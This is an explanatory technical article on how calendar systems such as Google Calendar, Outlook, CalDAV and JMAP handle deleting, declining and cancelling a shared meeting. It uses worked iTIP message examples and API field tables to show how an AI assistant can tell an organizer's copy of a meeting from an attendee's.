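# Removing, declining and cancelling meetings: what calendar operations do when an AI assistant carries them out

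## How one meeting sits on several people's calendars

When several people are invited to a meeting, each has an entry for it on their own calendar, and the calendar systems synchronize these entries by exchanging messages. Deleting an entry can therefore cancel the meeting for everyone or remove only one person from it, depending on whose entry it is. People now use AI assistants built on language models to read and change their calendars, and an assistant needs to determine what a deletion will do before making it.

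Suppose Ana organizes a weekly review on Tuesdays at 10:00 for 12 weeks and invites four people. Ben and Chloe use Google Calendar. Dev works at another company and uses Outlook. Eva keeps her calendar on a server that follows CalDAV, an open standard for storing calendars centrally and reaching them from different programs. Ana could be using any of the three.

### Five copies of one review

The review is on Ana's calendar and on the calendars of the other four, which makes five copies. According to Google's developer documentation, inviting someone to an event puts a copy of it on that person's calendar. The invited person can accept or reject the invitation and can also change the copy to some extent, for example by changing its colour or adding a reminder. Who else can see a copy depends on the calendar it is on. If Ana's calendar is private and Ben's is public, an invitation with the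 default visibility setting makes the review fully visible on Ben's calendar.

Some data is shared across all five copies, though, and some is private to one. Google's *Extended properties*, a guide to attaching hidden data to events, describes the same division. All attendees can see and edit shared data, while private data belongs to one attendee's local "copy" (Google's quotation marks). CalDAV makes a similar division. *Scheduling Extensions to CalDAV* (Daboo and Desruisseaux, 2012) requires a server to let Eva change her own answer, her reminders and whether the entry blocks out her time. Ana typically controls the start, end, place and title.

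All five copies carry the same identifier, a string of characters that the user normally never sees. *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)* (Daboo, 2009), the standard for scheduling messages between calendar systems, makes this identifier the primary key for matching a message to an entry. When Ana changes the review, Dev's program looks for an entry with that identifier. If it finds one, it treats the message as an update to a meeting Dev already has; if not, it treats the message as a new invitation. Because the program matches identifiers rather than titles, two entries called "Weekly review" can be unrelated meetings, and a renamed entry can still be a copy of Ana's.

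How reliably a change reaches the other copies depends on how it gets there. If Ana uses Google Calendar, she can update the meeting without emailing her guests, and according to Google's *Invite people to your Calendar event*, Ben's and Chloe's calendars will normally still change. People on other systems get an email, which updates their calendar according to the settings of their own service, so Dev's and Eva's copies depend on that email. Even on Google Calendar, Chloe may have no copy of the review until she answers "Yes" or "Maybe" in the email, if she has chosen to add invitations only from senders she knows or not to add them automatically. An assistant that works on Ana's calendar therefore cannot assume that all five copies exist, although they usually do.

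### Organizer and attendees

Ana is the organizer of the review, and the other four are attendees, which Google Calendar calls guests. Daboo defines the organizer as the calendar user who initiates the exchange, for instance by proposing a meeting, and the attendees as the users the organizer asks to take part. The organizer has "complete control" over the master version of the event. Attendees cannot change that version directly, but they can answer the invitation and suggest a different time or place, which the organizer can turn down.

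The organizer's power to cancel a meeting follows from this. CalConnect's *iTIP*, a short developer guide to the open standard, says the organizer can update or cancel the event at any time. Microsoft's *Cancel a meeting* gives the same rule for Outlook, where only the organizer, the person who sends the meeting request, can send an update or a cancellation.

Being the organizer has little to do with rank or with who leads the discussion. Daboo distinguishes the organizer from the chair so that an assistant can handle the logistics of a meeting that somebody else runs. Ana's manager could chair the review every week but, as an attendee, could not cancel it from his own calendar. The organizer can also be a shared calendar instead of a person. In Google's *Concepts overview*, the organizer of a team trip to Hawaii is the team's shared calendar, and two attendees, Susan and Wei, have copies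 on their own calendars.

A meeting can also lose its organizer. Google warns administrators that if they delete or suspend a user without first dealing with that person's events, the events will have no organizer who can change or cancel them. If Ana left her company in week six, the remaining reviews could stay on her colleagues' calendars with nobody able to cancel them in the usual way. When an organizer drops out, Daboo's remedy is for the attendees to agree outside the calendar system on a new organizer, who then sends a revised invitation.

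A meeting has one overall status, which the organizer sets to tentative, confirmed or cancelled. Each attendee also has their own response status, for which Google lists four values: no response yet, declined, tentative and accepted. When Ben answers "No", his response status changes but the status of the review does not. Even if all four attendees declined, the review would remain scheduled until Ana cancelled it.

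### Five operations that people call "removing"

In everyday speech "removing" a meeting covers at least five different acts.

The first is to delete one's own copy, which takes the entry off one calendar. Whether anything happens elsewhere depends on the owner's role and on the calendar system. Declining is an answer to the organizer, and the meeting goes on without the person who declined. The two can be hard to tell apart on the attendee's screen. The University of Waterloo's *Managing appointments and meetings in Outlook*, a guide for its staff and students, warns that a meeting disappears from the calendar once the user declines it. Dev would see the same empty hour in either case, but what Ana hears would differ.

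Cancelling calls the meeting off for all attendees, and only Ana can do it. She can also remove one attendee, such as Dev, and keep the meeting for the rest. Under iTIP, she does this by sending Dev the same kind of message that cancels a whole meeting, but without changing the review's overall status.

Hiding a calendar removes nothing from it. Google offers hiding for whole calendars, as an alternative to deleting one that the user might need again, so hiding the calendar with the review on it also hides everything else there. Deleting the calendar instead can cancel meetings for other people. Daboo and Desruisseaux require a CalDAV server that deletes a calendar to process the removal of every shared meeting on it. If Ana kept the review on a separate project calendar and deleted that calendar to tidy up, the server would by default send cancellations for the review and every other meeting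 she organized there.

| Operation | Who may do it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one's own copy | Anyone, on their own calendar | An attendee's deletion leaves the meeting standing for the others; the organizer's often cancels it for all |
| Decline | An attendee | The attendee, whose response changes, and the organizer, if the answer arrives |
| Cancel for all | The organizer | Everyone |
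| Remove one attendee | The organizer | That attendee; the meeting goes on for the rest |
| Hide from view | Anyone, on their own screen | Nobody else |

The operation in the first row causes most of the trouble. It is the only one whose effect on other people depends on who performs it, and "delete" is also the most natural word for a user to say and the most natural command for an assistant to choose.

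### The same sentence from Ana and from Ben

Suppose Ana has organized a review meeting and tells her assistant, "Remove Tuesday's review," and the assistant deletes the entry. In Google Calendar, according to Google's *Delete an event*, this removes the event from her calendar and from the calendars of everyone she invited, although it may take a while to disappear from theirs. On a CalDAV server, deleting the organizer's entry sends each attendee a cancellation by default, without any further instruction from Ana or her program. That is right if Ana wanted to cancel the review, but it is a serious error if she only wanted her own hour back and expected the others to meet without her.

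A Microsoft forum moderator, replying in February to Liu's question *can not cancel teams meeting* (2026), wrote that when an organizer cancels a meeting in Outlook without sending a notice, it leaves the organizer's calendar but generally stays on the attendees' calendars, marked as cancelled, until each attendee removes it. This is a support answer, not product documentation, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, Ana's calendar could be clear while four other people still have an entry for 10:00 and have received no message about it.

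Now Ben says the same sentence to his assistant. His entry has the same title and time as Ana's, and the assistant may well use the same command, but this time Google Calendar takes the review off Ben's calendar and tells Ana that he has declined. Ana, Chloe, Dev and Eva still have their meeting, and nothing Ben's assistant does to his copy can cancel it for them. Google tells users who wonder why an event they deleted is still on other people's calendars that the event's owner may need to delete it. If Ben thought he was cancelling the review for the whole group, he now wrongly believes it is off and may tell Chloe not to come.

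Ana may not notice that Ben has dropped out. By default, Google emails her when a guest responds and updates the guest list on her event. If she opts out of those emails, she will find Ben's answer only by opening the event, and she won't find Dev's even there. According to Google's *Track responses to your event*, an organizer who turns off response emails for an event no longer receives answers from guests on other systems, such as Outlook, and can't see them in the guest list either.

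Dev may also delete the meeting without telling Ana. North Central's *Cancel a Meeting in Outlook*, a set of instructions for Mac users, says an attendee can choose "Send", which tells the organizer that they have declined, or "Don't Send", which deletes the meeting without alerting the organizer. The University of Waterloo warns that without a response the organizer cannot know whether the person plans to attend. Suppose Dev accepted the invitation in the first week and deletes the review in the fifth, choosing "Don't Send". Ana's copy will still list him as accepted, so she will expect him at 10:00.

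If an assistant mistakenly deletes the meeting from Ana's calendar, the deletion affects four other people, but they will probably ask her about it, since most of them will see the meeting disappear or get a message. Deleting it from an attendee's calendar by mistake does less damage but is easier to miss, because only that attendee would notice the missing entry, and they no longer have it to remind them of the meeting.

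These complications don't arise when an entry has nobody else on it. Suppose Ana has also blocked out 9:00 to 10:00 on Tuesdays to prepare. She has invited no one, so there are no other copies, nobody can decline, and there is no one to send a cancellation to. When a user deletes an entry, a CalDAV server checks its data for an organizer and attendees. If it finds none, it removes the entry and sends nothing, which is what most people expect "delete" to do. If Ana has given her team access to her whole calendar, they will see the preparation hour disappear, but they were looking at her entry, not at copies on their own calendars.

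## The messages that cancel a meeting or decline an invitation

Deleting an entry that has an organizer and attendees usually makes the calendar system send somebody a message. Programs from different makers can read each other's messages because they write them in iCalendar, the standard text format for calendar data, and follow iTIP, the scheduling standard that Daboo edited. The iTIP messages mainly used when a meeting comes off a calendar are the organizer's CANCEL and the attendee's REPLY.

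### Eight methods and who may send them

Every iTIP message has a METHOD line that identifies its type. Daboo defines eight methods and lays down who may send each of them.

| Method | Sender | Use for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| PUBLISH | Organizer | Post an event that anyone may add to a calendar, with no answer expected |
| REQUEST | Organizer (an attendee only to delegate) | Invite people, or update a meeting they already have |
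| REPLY | Attendee | Answer an invitation |
| ADD | Organizer | Add dates to an existing meeting |
| CANCEL | Organizer | Call off a meeting, or withdraw a person's invitation |
| REFRESH | Attendee | Ask for the latest version |
| COUNTER | Attendee | Propose a different time, place or other change |
| DECLINECOUNTER | Organizer | Turn down such a proposal |

iTIP has no method for deleting an event. When a person deletes an entry from one calendar, the other calendars change only if a message follows. An attendee is not allowed to send a CANCEL, so if Ben asks his assistant to call off Ana's meeting, the assistant can only decline for him or propose a change with a COUNTER message. The proposed version of the event may have the status "cancelled", so Ben could in principle suggest calling the meeting off, but Ana would decide, and her program need not support COUNTER.

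Daboo lets developers implement only part of the standard, but expects any program that handles events to process CANCEL and REPLY, as well as the lines that identify a meeting and its version. A program may ignore the line that gives a meeting's overall status, which causes some difficulty when an organizer removes a single person.

### What a decline contains

Suppose Ana has also invited the same four people to a one-off budget meeting on Thursday 15 October 2026, from 14:00 to 15:00. Ben can't come, and his calendar program sends Ana this message. The notes after the arrows are explanations. A real message also has opening and closing lines and the name of the program that produced it.

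```
METHOD:REPLY                                       <- an answer to an invitation
UID:budget-7f3a                                    <- which meeting
ORGANIZER:mailto:ana@example.com                   <- whose meeting it is
ATTENDEE;PARTSTAT=DECLINED:mailto:ben@example.com  <- who is answering, and the answer
SEQUENCE:0                                         <- the version Ben is answering
DTSTAMP:20261008T093000Z                           <- when the program wrote the message
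COMMENT:Travelling that day                        <- an optional note to Ana
```

UID, the shared identifier, must match the one in Ana's invitation. ORGANIZER is Ana's address. PARTSTAT, short for participation status, is Ben's answer, which in a REPLY can be ACCEPTED, DECLINED, TENTATIVE or DELEGATED. DELEGATED means that somebody else will go in his place. SEQUENCE is the version number of the invitation, which Ben's program copies unchanged. DTSTAMP is when the program wrote the message, in universal time.

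Ben's REPLY leaves out the meeting's title and time. Daboo makes both optional in a REPLY because Ana's program finds the meeting by its UID. If Ben's program includes them, or the meeting's overall STATUS, it must keep the values from the invitation. Someone who wants to change the details has to send a COUNTER.

These restrictions explain why a REPLY changes only one person's status. It has a single ATTENDEE line, which must contain the replying attendee's address, and everything else either identifies the meeting or repeats what Ana wrote. So Ben can't use it to answer for Chloe or mark the meeting as cancelled.

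Daboo and Desruisseaux describe how a CalDAV server handles Ben's reply. The server looks for the matching entry on Ana's calendar and should ignore the reply if it finds none. Otherwise, it changes Ben's PARTSTAT on Ana's entry to DECLINED and should then send the other attendees an update with his new status. Chloe can therefore see on her copy that Ben isn't coming, although Ben's program sent the reply only to Ana.

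People often answer through somebody else, and iTIP's SENT-BY parameter gives the address of the person who acted. A human assistant with their own calendar address can appear there. An AI assistant working through Ben's account will usually have no separate address, so Ana would probably see an ordinary answer from Ben, with no sign that software chose it.

### What a cancellation contains

On Monday 12 October Ana calls the budget meeting off. Her message looks much like Ben's, with a few differences that matter.

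```
METHOD:CANCEL                      <- a withdrawal by the organizer
UID:budget-7f3a                    <- the same meeting
ORGANIZER:mailto:ana@example.com   <- the only person who may send this
ATTENDEE:mailto:ben@example.com    <- the people it affects
ATTENDEE:mailto:chloe@example.com
ATTENDEE:mailto:dev@example.com
ATTENDEE:mailto:eva@example.com
SEQUENCE:1                         <- one higher than the invitation
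STATUS:CANCELLED                   <- the whole meeting is off
DTSTAMP:20261012T081500Z           <- when the program wrote the message
```

A CANCEL has no PARTSTAT because attendees' answers no longer matter. A REPLY can omit SEQUENCE if its value is zero, but Daboo requires SEQUENCE in every CANCEL and requires the organizer's program to increase it each time. For a recurring meeting, a RECURRENCE-ID line limits the message to a particular date.

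The organizer must send a CANCEL to every attendee it affects, either in one message to all of them or in separate messages to different groups. Ben is on the list even though he has declined. In Daboo's example, the organizer also sends the cancellation to an attendee who has already declined.

The start time is optional here too, since the recipient's program again finds the entry by its UID.

What the recipient then sees varies. For a CalDAV server, Daboo and Desruisseaux specify that the server updates Eva's entry to reflect what Ana sent, but not that it erases the entry, so Eva's program might still display the meeting, marked as cancelled. The server also puts the message in a separate inbox so that the program can alert her, and the program typically removes the message once she acknowledges the change.

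When Ana sends Eva a scheduling message, the server checks whether Ana may send her such messages, but not whether Ana may edit Eva's calendar. Daboo and Desruisseaux note that a message can change entries on a calendar that the sender otherwise has no permission to read or edit. People need this ability to cancel meetings with anyone outside their own team, but it also means that restricting an assistant to Ana's calendar does not prevent it from changing other people's.

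### Removing one person with the same message

Suppose Ana keeps the budget meeting but no longer needs Dev. Her program sends Dev a CANCEL and takes him off the attendee list in her own copy. Daboo's example of such a message includes the comment "You're off the hook for this meeting". Ana's program may also send the remaining attendees a REQUEST with the shorter list, though it does not have to.

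| | Cancelling the whole meeting | Removing only Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the CANCEL | All four attendees | Dev |
| ATTENDEE lines | Some or all of the attendees | Dev |
| STATUS | Must be CANCELLED | Must be absent |
| SEQUENCE | Goes up | Goes up |
| Ana's copy | Cancelled | Still stands, without Dev |
| What the others receive | The same CANCEL | Possibly an update |

The STATUS line is the only dependable difference in the data. The number of ATTENDEE lines is unreliable because Ana's program may split a full cancellation into separate messages, so Dev could receive one that lists only him even though the whole meeting is off. An assistant reading Dev's messages therefore needs to check for STATUS before telling him what has happened. If the line is missing, the assistant should report that Ana has withdrawn his invitation. If the assistant tells him instead that the meeting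 is cancelled, he may pass this on to Chloe, who is still expected at 14:00.

Some programs may be unable to make the distinction because, as noted, Daboo allows a partial implementation to ignore STATUS. Such a program can still correctly clear Dev's calendar, since he has no meeting to attend in either case, but it can't show him why. One of the standard's own examples also cancels a published baseball game without a STATUS line, although the general rule requires the line when the entire event is off. The omission does little harm there, because a published event has no attendees to remove, but it is a reason for an assistant not to treat a missing STATUS as complete proof that an event is still on.

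An organizer can also send a CANCEL to somebody she never invited. If Ben forwards Ana's invitation to a colleague who then replies to her, Ana may add the colleague to the meeting, ignore the reply, or send a CANCEL to make clear that the colleague is not on the list, which doesn't affect the meeting itself.

### Recognizing messages that arrive late

Messages can arrive out of order. If Ana moves the meeting and then cancels it, but the first message arrives last, a program that applies messages as they arrive could put the cancelled meeting back on Dev's calendar. SEQUENCE and DTSTAMP exist largely to prevent this.

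Ana's program must raise SEQUENCE when she changes a meeting's start, end, duration, pattern of repetition or overall status. It must also raise it for any other change that she thinks could affect people's answers, such as a move to a distant location. Attendees never raise the number. A receiving program first matches the UID, then uses the message with the highest SEQUENCE, or the one with the later DTSTAMP if two messages have the same number.

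Suppose Ana had moved the budget meeting before cancelling it, and the message about the move reached Dev last.

| Ana sends | Message | SEQUENCE | Reaches Dev | What his program should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 8 October | REQUEST for 14:00 | 0 | First | Add the meeting |
| Friday 9 October | REQUEST moving it to 16:00 | 1 | Third | Ignore the message |
| Monday 12 October | CANCEL | 2 | Second | Cancel the meeting |

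Friday's message has a lower number than the cancellation, and Daboo requires programs to ignore such messages. Dev's program can do this only if it still has the number 2 on record. If it had deleted its record of the meeting, it would find no entry with that UID and could mistake Friday's update for a new invitation. Programs therefore need to store the UID, SEQUENCE and DTSTAMP of the messages they have processed.

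The same method puts replies in order. Suppose Ben accepts the original invitation at 09:10 and declines it at 09:30, but his acceptance arrives last. Both replies have SEQUENCE 0, so Ana's program compares their DTSTAMP values and keeps the decline, which is later. To do this, it needs to store the SEQUENCE and DTSTAMP of each attendee's latest reply separately.

A reply can also concern an old version of the meeting. If Ben declines 14:00 after Ana has moved the meeting to 16:00, his REPLY has SEQUENCE 0 while her copy is at 1. Daboo allows Ana's program to show her the mismatch and let her decide whether to accept the reply. That seems sensible, since Ben may well be free at 16:00.

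CalDAV goes further. When the organizer reschedules a meeting, Daboo and Desruisseaux require the server to reset every other person's status to "no answer yet". Ben declined a 14:00 meeting, so moving it to 16:00 erases his answer. If he had also deleted his copy, the server would find no matching entry when Ana's update arrived and would create a new one. The meeting his assistant removed last week would then be back on his calendar. The assistant would not have failed, because Ben is still on Ana's list of attendees and she is now asking whether he can come at 16:00.

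### Sending the messages by email

Daboo deliberately does not specify how iTIP messages are sent. They are commonly sent by email, under a companion standard called iMIP (RFC 6047). The email contains the iCalendar text in a form that the recipient's calendar program can recognize and act on.

If Ana's assistant sends the four attendees an ordinary email saying the budget meeting is off, they will know not to come, but the meeting will stay on their calendars because the email contains no calendar data. An assistant with both email and calendar tools can easily make the mistake of sending only an email, because the email looks like a cancellation to a person.

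Email can reach people on any system, but the sender's server often can't confirm whether a message arrived. Daboo and Desruisseaux give such messages a separate status, which means that the server has sent the message but has no explicit information about delivery.

The CalDAV rules cover people whose calendars are on the same system, and they allow the server to email everyone else. If Ana deletes a meeting with Eva, who shares her CalDAV server, and Dev, who uses his company's separate system, the server can change Eva's copy directly and email Dev.

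### How a CalDAV server turns a deletion into a message

In the exchanges described so far, a program has to write the CANCEL or REPLY. Daboo and Desruisseaux give this job to the server, so a program only has to create, change or delete an entry, and the server works out which messages should follow. Developers sometimes call this implicit scheduling.

When a program deletes an entry, the server compares the ORGANIZER line with the calendar owner's addresses. If they match, as on Ana's calendar, the server sends a CANCEL to each attendee. On Ben's calendar they don't match, but an ATTENDEE line contains his address, so the server sends Ana a REPLY with PARTSTAT set to DECLINED.

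Ben could also have changed his answer to "declined" and kept the entry. The server would have sent the same kind of REPLY, so Ana can't tell from the message whether he still has the meeting on his calendar.

The server compares the ORGANIZER line with the calendar's owner, not with the person who has logged in. If Ana lets a colleague or an AI assistant edit her calendar, a deletion they make counts as hers and cancels the meeting. CalDAV lets her limit this through separate permissions, one for the messages an organizer sends, including invitations and cancellations, and another for an attendee's replies. An assistant with only the second can decline meetings for her but cannot send cancellations by deleting a meeting. She cannot let an assistant send invitations without also letting it send cancellations.

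#### When the server stays silent

A parameter called SCHEDULE-AGENT determines who is responsible for the messages to a particular person. It has three standard values:

- SERVER, the default, makes the server send them.
- CLIENT means that the user's calendar program will send them itself.
- NONE means that nobody sends any.

In Ana's copy, the parameter belongs to each ATTENDEE line, so its value can differ from person to person. Suppose her program emailed Dev's invitation itself and marked his line CLIENT. When she deletes the meeting, the server sends a CANCEL to Ben, Chloe and Eva but not to Dev. Unless her program also sends him a cancellation, the meeting stays on his calendar. In Ben's copy, the parameter belongs to the ORGANIZER line and controls whether the server sends his replies to Ana.

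Ana's assistant cannot delete a meeting quietly by first changing everyone's value from SERVER to NONE. Daboo and Desruisseaux specify that when an organizer makes this change to an existing meeting, the server sends the attendee a CANCEL at that point, since it will no longer keep that person informed. The attendees would hear of the cancellation before the assistant deleted anything.

Attendees have an easier way to leave without a message. A program can add an extra instruction, a header called Schedule-Reply, to its delete request. If the value is F, for false, the server removes Ben's copy and sends Ana nothing. If the value is T or the header is missing, the server sends the decline. The header exists mainly for security and privacy, because someone who receives an unwanted invitation from a stranger may want to remove it without confirming that anyone has seen it. For a colleague's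 meeting, sending no decline leaves the organizer with an outdated answer, as "Don't Send" does in Outlook.

Organizers have no corresponding header, which seems reasonable. An attendee who leaves without sending a notice affects one place at the meeting, but an organizer who did so would leave four people with an entry for a meeting she had dropped.

#### Changes that count as deletions

A program can also trigger these messages without requesting a deletion. If Ana's assistant tries to turn the budget meeting into a private note by stripping out the organizer and attendees, the server treats the change as a removal and sends cancellations. Moving the entry between her calendars sends no messages if the program uses the CalDAV move command. If the assistant lacks that command and instead creates a new entry and deletes the old one, the deletion will send a CANCEL to everybody.

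CalDAV also lets a program avoid deleting a meeting based on old information. An assistant may read an entry, ask the user to confirm, and get an answer an hour later, by which time the meeting may have changed. When a program reads an entry, the server supplies a short code called a schedule tag, and the program can make its deletion conditional on that code being unchanged. If Ana has moved the meeting in the meantime, the code on Ben's copy will have changed and the server will refuse the deletion. The code does not change when another attendee replies, so Chloe's acceptance won't block the deletion.

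### Asking for the messages explicitly

JMAP is a newer, general protocol that programs use to synchronize mail, calendars and contacts with a server. *JSON Meta Application Protocol (JMAP) for Calendars* (Jenkins and Douglass, 2026) extends it to events. A server can offer the same calendar through both CalDAV and JMAP, although the functions may differ between them. JMAP still uses iTIP for scheduling, and an event still has the same UID in different people's accounts.

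The document is still an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, rather than a finished standard. The draft, now at revision 35 and dated 25 November 2026, is in the queue for publication, but its status there is "blocked: Reference Not Received", which means that the editors are waiting for another document that it cites. A likely cause is the revised format for event data, which the draft relies on heavily and which is also still a draft. The official record also lists the calendar draft as in a last call for comments within its working group, so it could still change.

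Jenkins and Douglass also give rules for working out when a person is free. Under these rules, an event with the status "cancelled" does not count as busy time for anyone, while an event that one person has declined stops counting only for that person.

Under JMAP, a program specifies whether the server should send scheduling messages. A user of Stalwart, a mail and calendar server, describes how this works in a bug report entitled *JMAP Calendar scheduling does not generate invitations for internal attendees*. According to the user, `CalendarEvent/set`, the call for creating or changing events, accepts an argument named `sendSchedulingMessages`, and a server must send the messages when it is true. The user set it to true when creating an event, but attendees on the same server got no invitation. This is one person's account of both the rule and the fault, so it is weak evidence of how common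 the problem is.

The report describes creating an event, not deleting one, but JMAP programs use the same kind of call for both, so the choice of whether to notify attendees probably applies to deletions too. If it does, an assistant removing the budget meeting for Ana would have to decide whether to delete the entry and whether to ask the server to tell the attendees. Under CalDAV, the danger is that an assistant cancels a meeting for four people when it meant only to remove it from one calendar. With JMAP, it could also make the opposite mistake and delete the meeting from Ana's calendar without telling the other four, who would still turn up.

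## Finding the right event and the user's role in it

Before changing a calendar, an assistant needs to find the event the user means and determine the calendar owner's role in it. It does this through a programming interface, which is the Google Calendar API for Google Calendar and Microsoft Graph for Outlook. Both return an event as a set of named fields, which the assistant should use to check whose calendar the event is on, who organizes the meeting, who else is invited and whether it has already been cancelled.

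### From a description to a single event

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to remove "Tuesday's review", and her calendar that day has a weekly review and a contract review with a client. The assistant can compare the times and attendees with anything else she has said. If both entries still fit, it should ask her which she means, because a wrong guess could send a cancellation to the client.

Dates can also cause mistakes, because Graph gives times in UTC by default. In Microsoft's *Create Outlook events in a shared or delegated calendar*, a worked example for developers, a dinner at 18:00 Pacific time on 25 December starts at 02:00 UTC on 26 December. An assistant that compared dates without converting to local time would look for the dinner on the wrong day. Graph's ordinary list of events shows a recurring meeting only once, as a series, so the assistant has to check whether an identifier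 refers to one occurrence or the whole series.

Two search results can be copies of the same meeting, for example if the assistant can read both Ana's calendar and Chloe's. The assistant can recognize copies by their shared iCalendar identifier, which Google calls `iCalUID` and Graph calls `iCalUId`. But a program uses a separate `id` to fetch or delete an entry, and Google's *Events*, the reference for event fields, requires that `id` to be unique only within one calendar. The assistant therefore needs to store the calendar's identifier along with the event's. If it read Chloe's copy and then sent the deletion to Ana's calendar, it could cancel the review for everyone.

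A calendar search can miss a meeting, because an unanswered invitation from an unknown sender may not be on the calendar yet. An assistant that finds no match should tell the user instead of choosing the closest entry.

### The fields that reveal a role

Here is part of the weekly review as Google's API might return it from Ben's calendar. The notes after the arrows are explanations.

```
"status": "confirmed"                        <- the entry is live
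"creator":   {"email": "ana@example.com"}    <- who made the event
"organizer": {"email": "ana@example.com"}    <- no "self", so not the organizer's copy
"attendees": [
  {"email": "ben@example.com",
   "self": true,                             <- the owner of this calendar
   "responseStatus": "accepted"},            <- his answer
  {"email": "chloe@example.com",
   "responseStatus": "needsAction"} ... ]    <- no answer yet
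"eventType": "default"                       <- an ordinary event
```

The `self` field refers to the calendar on which this copy of the event appears, not to the person who has signed in. `organizer.self` is true on Ana's copy and false on Ben's. False is the default, so a program should treat a missing value as false. Each attendee in the guest list also has a `self` field (`attendees[].self`), which marks the calendar's owner in the same way. Graph's `isOrganizer` also depends on the calendar. Microsoft defines it as true if the calendar's owner is the organizer, including when a delegate organized the meeting for them.

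| What the assistant needs to know | Google Calendar API | Microsoft Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Does this calendar's owner organize the meeting? | `organizer.self` | `isOrganizer` |
| Who is the organizer? | `organizer` | `organizer` |
| Who made the event? | `creator` | No field |
| Who has an invitation? | `attendees` | `attendees` |
| Which attendee owns this calendar? | `attendees[].self` | No field; compare addresses |
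| What has the owner answered? | `responseStatus` in the owner's attendee entry | `responseStatus` |
| Could attendees be missing from the list? | `attendeesOmitted`, `guestsCanSeeOtherGuests` | `hideAttendees` |
| Is it already cancelled? | `status` | `isCancelled` |
| May attendees edit the meeting? | `guestsCanModify` | No field |
| Is the entry cut off from other copies? | `privateCopy` | No field |
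| Is it an ordinary event or a special kind? | `eventType` | No direct equivalent |

The owner's response shows whether there is anything left to decline. Microsoft's *responseStatus resource type* lists six values for Graph: `none`, `notResponded`, `tentativelyAccepted`, `accepted`, `declined` and `organizer`. Both `none` and `notResponded` mean that the person hasn't answered. In Microsoft's dinner example, `organizer` appears on the organizer's own copy of the event, where it can be used to check `isOrganizer`.

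Graph stores a user's answer to an invitation in two places, and the two may not match. In *How to get correct response status (accept/decline) of the event attendees*, a question on a Microsoft forum, Yang reported accepting a meeting and finding `accepted` in the event's own `responseStatus` but still `none` in the attendee list. This is only one user's report, but it suggests using the event's own field to find the calendar owner's answer. Google warns that someone who receives a forwarded invitation email could change the original guest's response, so a recorded answer may not be the guest's own.

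In Google's API, the status `cancelled` doesn't always mean that a meeting is off, because it also covers deleted entries. If Ben removes Ana's review from his own calendar, his copy can still be available with that status and all its details, even though the meeting is going ahead. Other deleted events may keep only an `id`. An assistant that treated the missing attendee list as empty would wrongly conclude that nobody else was invited.

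Changing a meeting's organizer can also leave a cancelled entry on the original organizer's calendar, even though the meeting continues under the new organizer. According to Google, this happens if the original organizer isn't on the attendee list.

### Entries that look like something else

#### The creator is not always the organizer

An event's organizer is the calendar on which it was made, which may not belong to the person who created it. If Chloe can edit Ana's calendar and adds a client meeting there, Ana is the organizer even though Chloe created the event. Google's help page on deleting events distinguishes events "that you created" from those "that you were invited to", which could reasonably lead an assistant to check `creator` to decide which it has. That would often work, but it can mislead the assistant when someone creates an event on another person's calendar.

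An event's creator and organizer can also become different later, because Google lets people transfer events to new owners and moving an event to another calendar changes its organizer. The assistant should ignore `creator` when deciding who can cancel a meeting, though the creator's name may help the user recognize the meeting.

#### A calendar can be the organizer

The team trip to Hawaii has `organizer.self` set to true on the team's shared calendar and false on Susan's and Wei's own calendars. Deleting the trip from Susan's calendar declines it for her, while deleting it from the team calendar cancels it for Wei as well. Susan's assistant may be able to delete either copy, so it has to determine which one it has found.

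Google calls any calendar other than a person's main one a secondary calendar. Since November 2025, each has had a single data owner, whose address Google provides in the `dataOwner` field. If Susan needs to ask someone about the team calendar, the assistant can use this field to tell her whom to contact.

Some software makes a person's main calendar the organizer of a meeting on a secondary one. Cronofy, a company that connects other programs to calendars, explains in its help page *Why do events in secondary Google calendars appear in my primary calendar* that this is because secondary calendars originally had no address that could receive attendees' emailed replies. The user sees the meeting twice and may ask an assistant to delete the duplicate. If the assistant deletes the copy on the main calendar, it removes the organizer's entry and may cancel the meeting for everybody.

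Microsoft 365 groups also have calendars. Microsoft states that Outlook automatically accepts all meeting requests on a group's behalf and that programs can decline meetings only on user calendars. An assistant that finds a meeting on a group calendar therefore can't assume that it can decline.

#### Entries made from emails and absences

Google Calendar can create an event from an email in Gmail, such as a flight confirmation. Since 30 May 2024, Google has listed the recipient's address as the organizer of these events. An assistant that checks only the organizer will conclude that the user is in charge of the event, but deleting it doesn't affect the flight booking. The assistant can recognize these events by their `eventType` value, `fromGmail`. Google doesn't let users add guests to them, so nobody else will receive a cancellation.

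Out-of-office entries cause the reverse mistake, where Ana's own holiday appears to be somebody else's event. Since February 2021, their organizer has been the placeholder address `unknownorganizer@calendar.google.com`. Here too, `eventType` identifies the entry, with the value `outOfOffice`.

#### An attendee may be able to edit

If Ana lets her guests modify the review, `guestsCanModify` is true. The default is false. Ana is still the organizer, and editing a meeting's agenda is a much smaller power than cancelling it.

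There is some evidence that the permission goes further. Shigeoka (2016), in *How to grant guests permission to modify events in Google Calendar*, reproduced instructions in which guests with this permission could change times or cancel events. But this is a ten-year-old blog post, and Google's current advice is that the owner may need to delete the event. An assistant should treat Ben as an attendee whatever the value of `guestsCanModify`. If he wants the meeting called off, Ana should decide.

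When the related field `privateCopy` is true, Google doesn't pass changes to the entry on to other copies of the event. A program can create such an entry by importing an existing event, and the entry may still list an organizer and attendees. Deleting it should remove the event only from that calendar, so an assistant shouldn't tell the user that it has declined or cancelled the meeting.

#### The attendee list can be short or hidden

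An organizer can hide guests from one another. When they do, `guestsCanSeeOtherGuests` is false in Google Calendar and `hideAttendees` is true in Graph, where each attendee sees only themselves. Ben's copy could list only Ben and look like his own appointment, but the organizer field would still contain Ana's name.

A program can also shorten the list by accident. Google's API lets it set a maximum number of attendees to return. If the meeting has more attendees than that, the API returns only the participant, according to a copy of Google's documentation in Chromium, the open-source browser project. A program that asks for at most 50 attendees of a 60-person meeting therefore gets one. On Ana's copy, that could make a large meeting look like a private entry. The `attendeesOmitted` field shows when attendees have been left out, and the assistant can then read the event again without the limit.

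Groups make the count even less certain because one group address can stand for many people. Google's *Invite groups to calendar events* gives a limit of 100,000 guests invited this way. Someone without permission to see a group's members can't see them in the event, and nobody can view the ordinary guest list of an event with more than 200 guests. While Google processes a large group, the field `attendees[].asyncOperation` is `inProgress`. According to Google's *Class EventAttendee*, guests' responses don't reach other guests' copies of an event with more than 200 guests.

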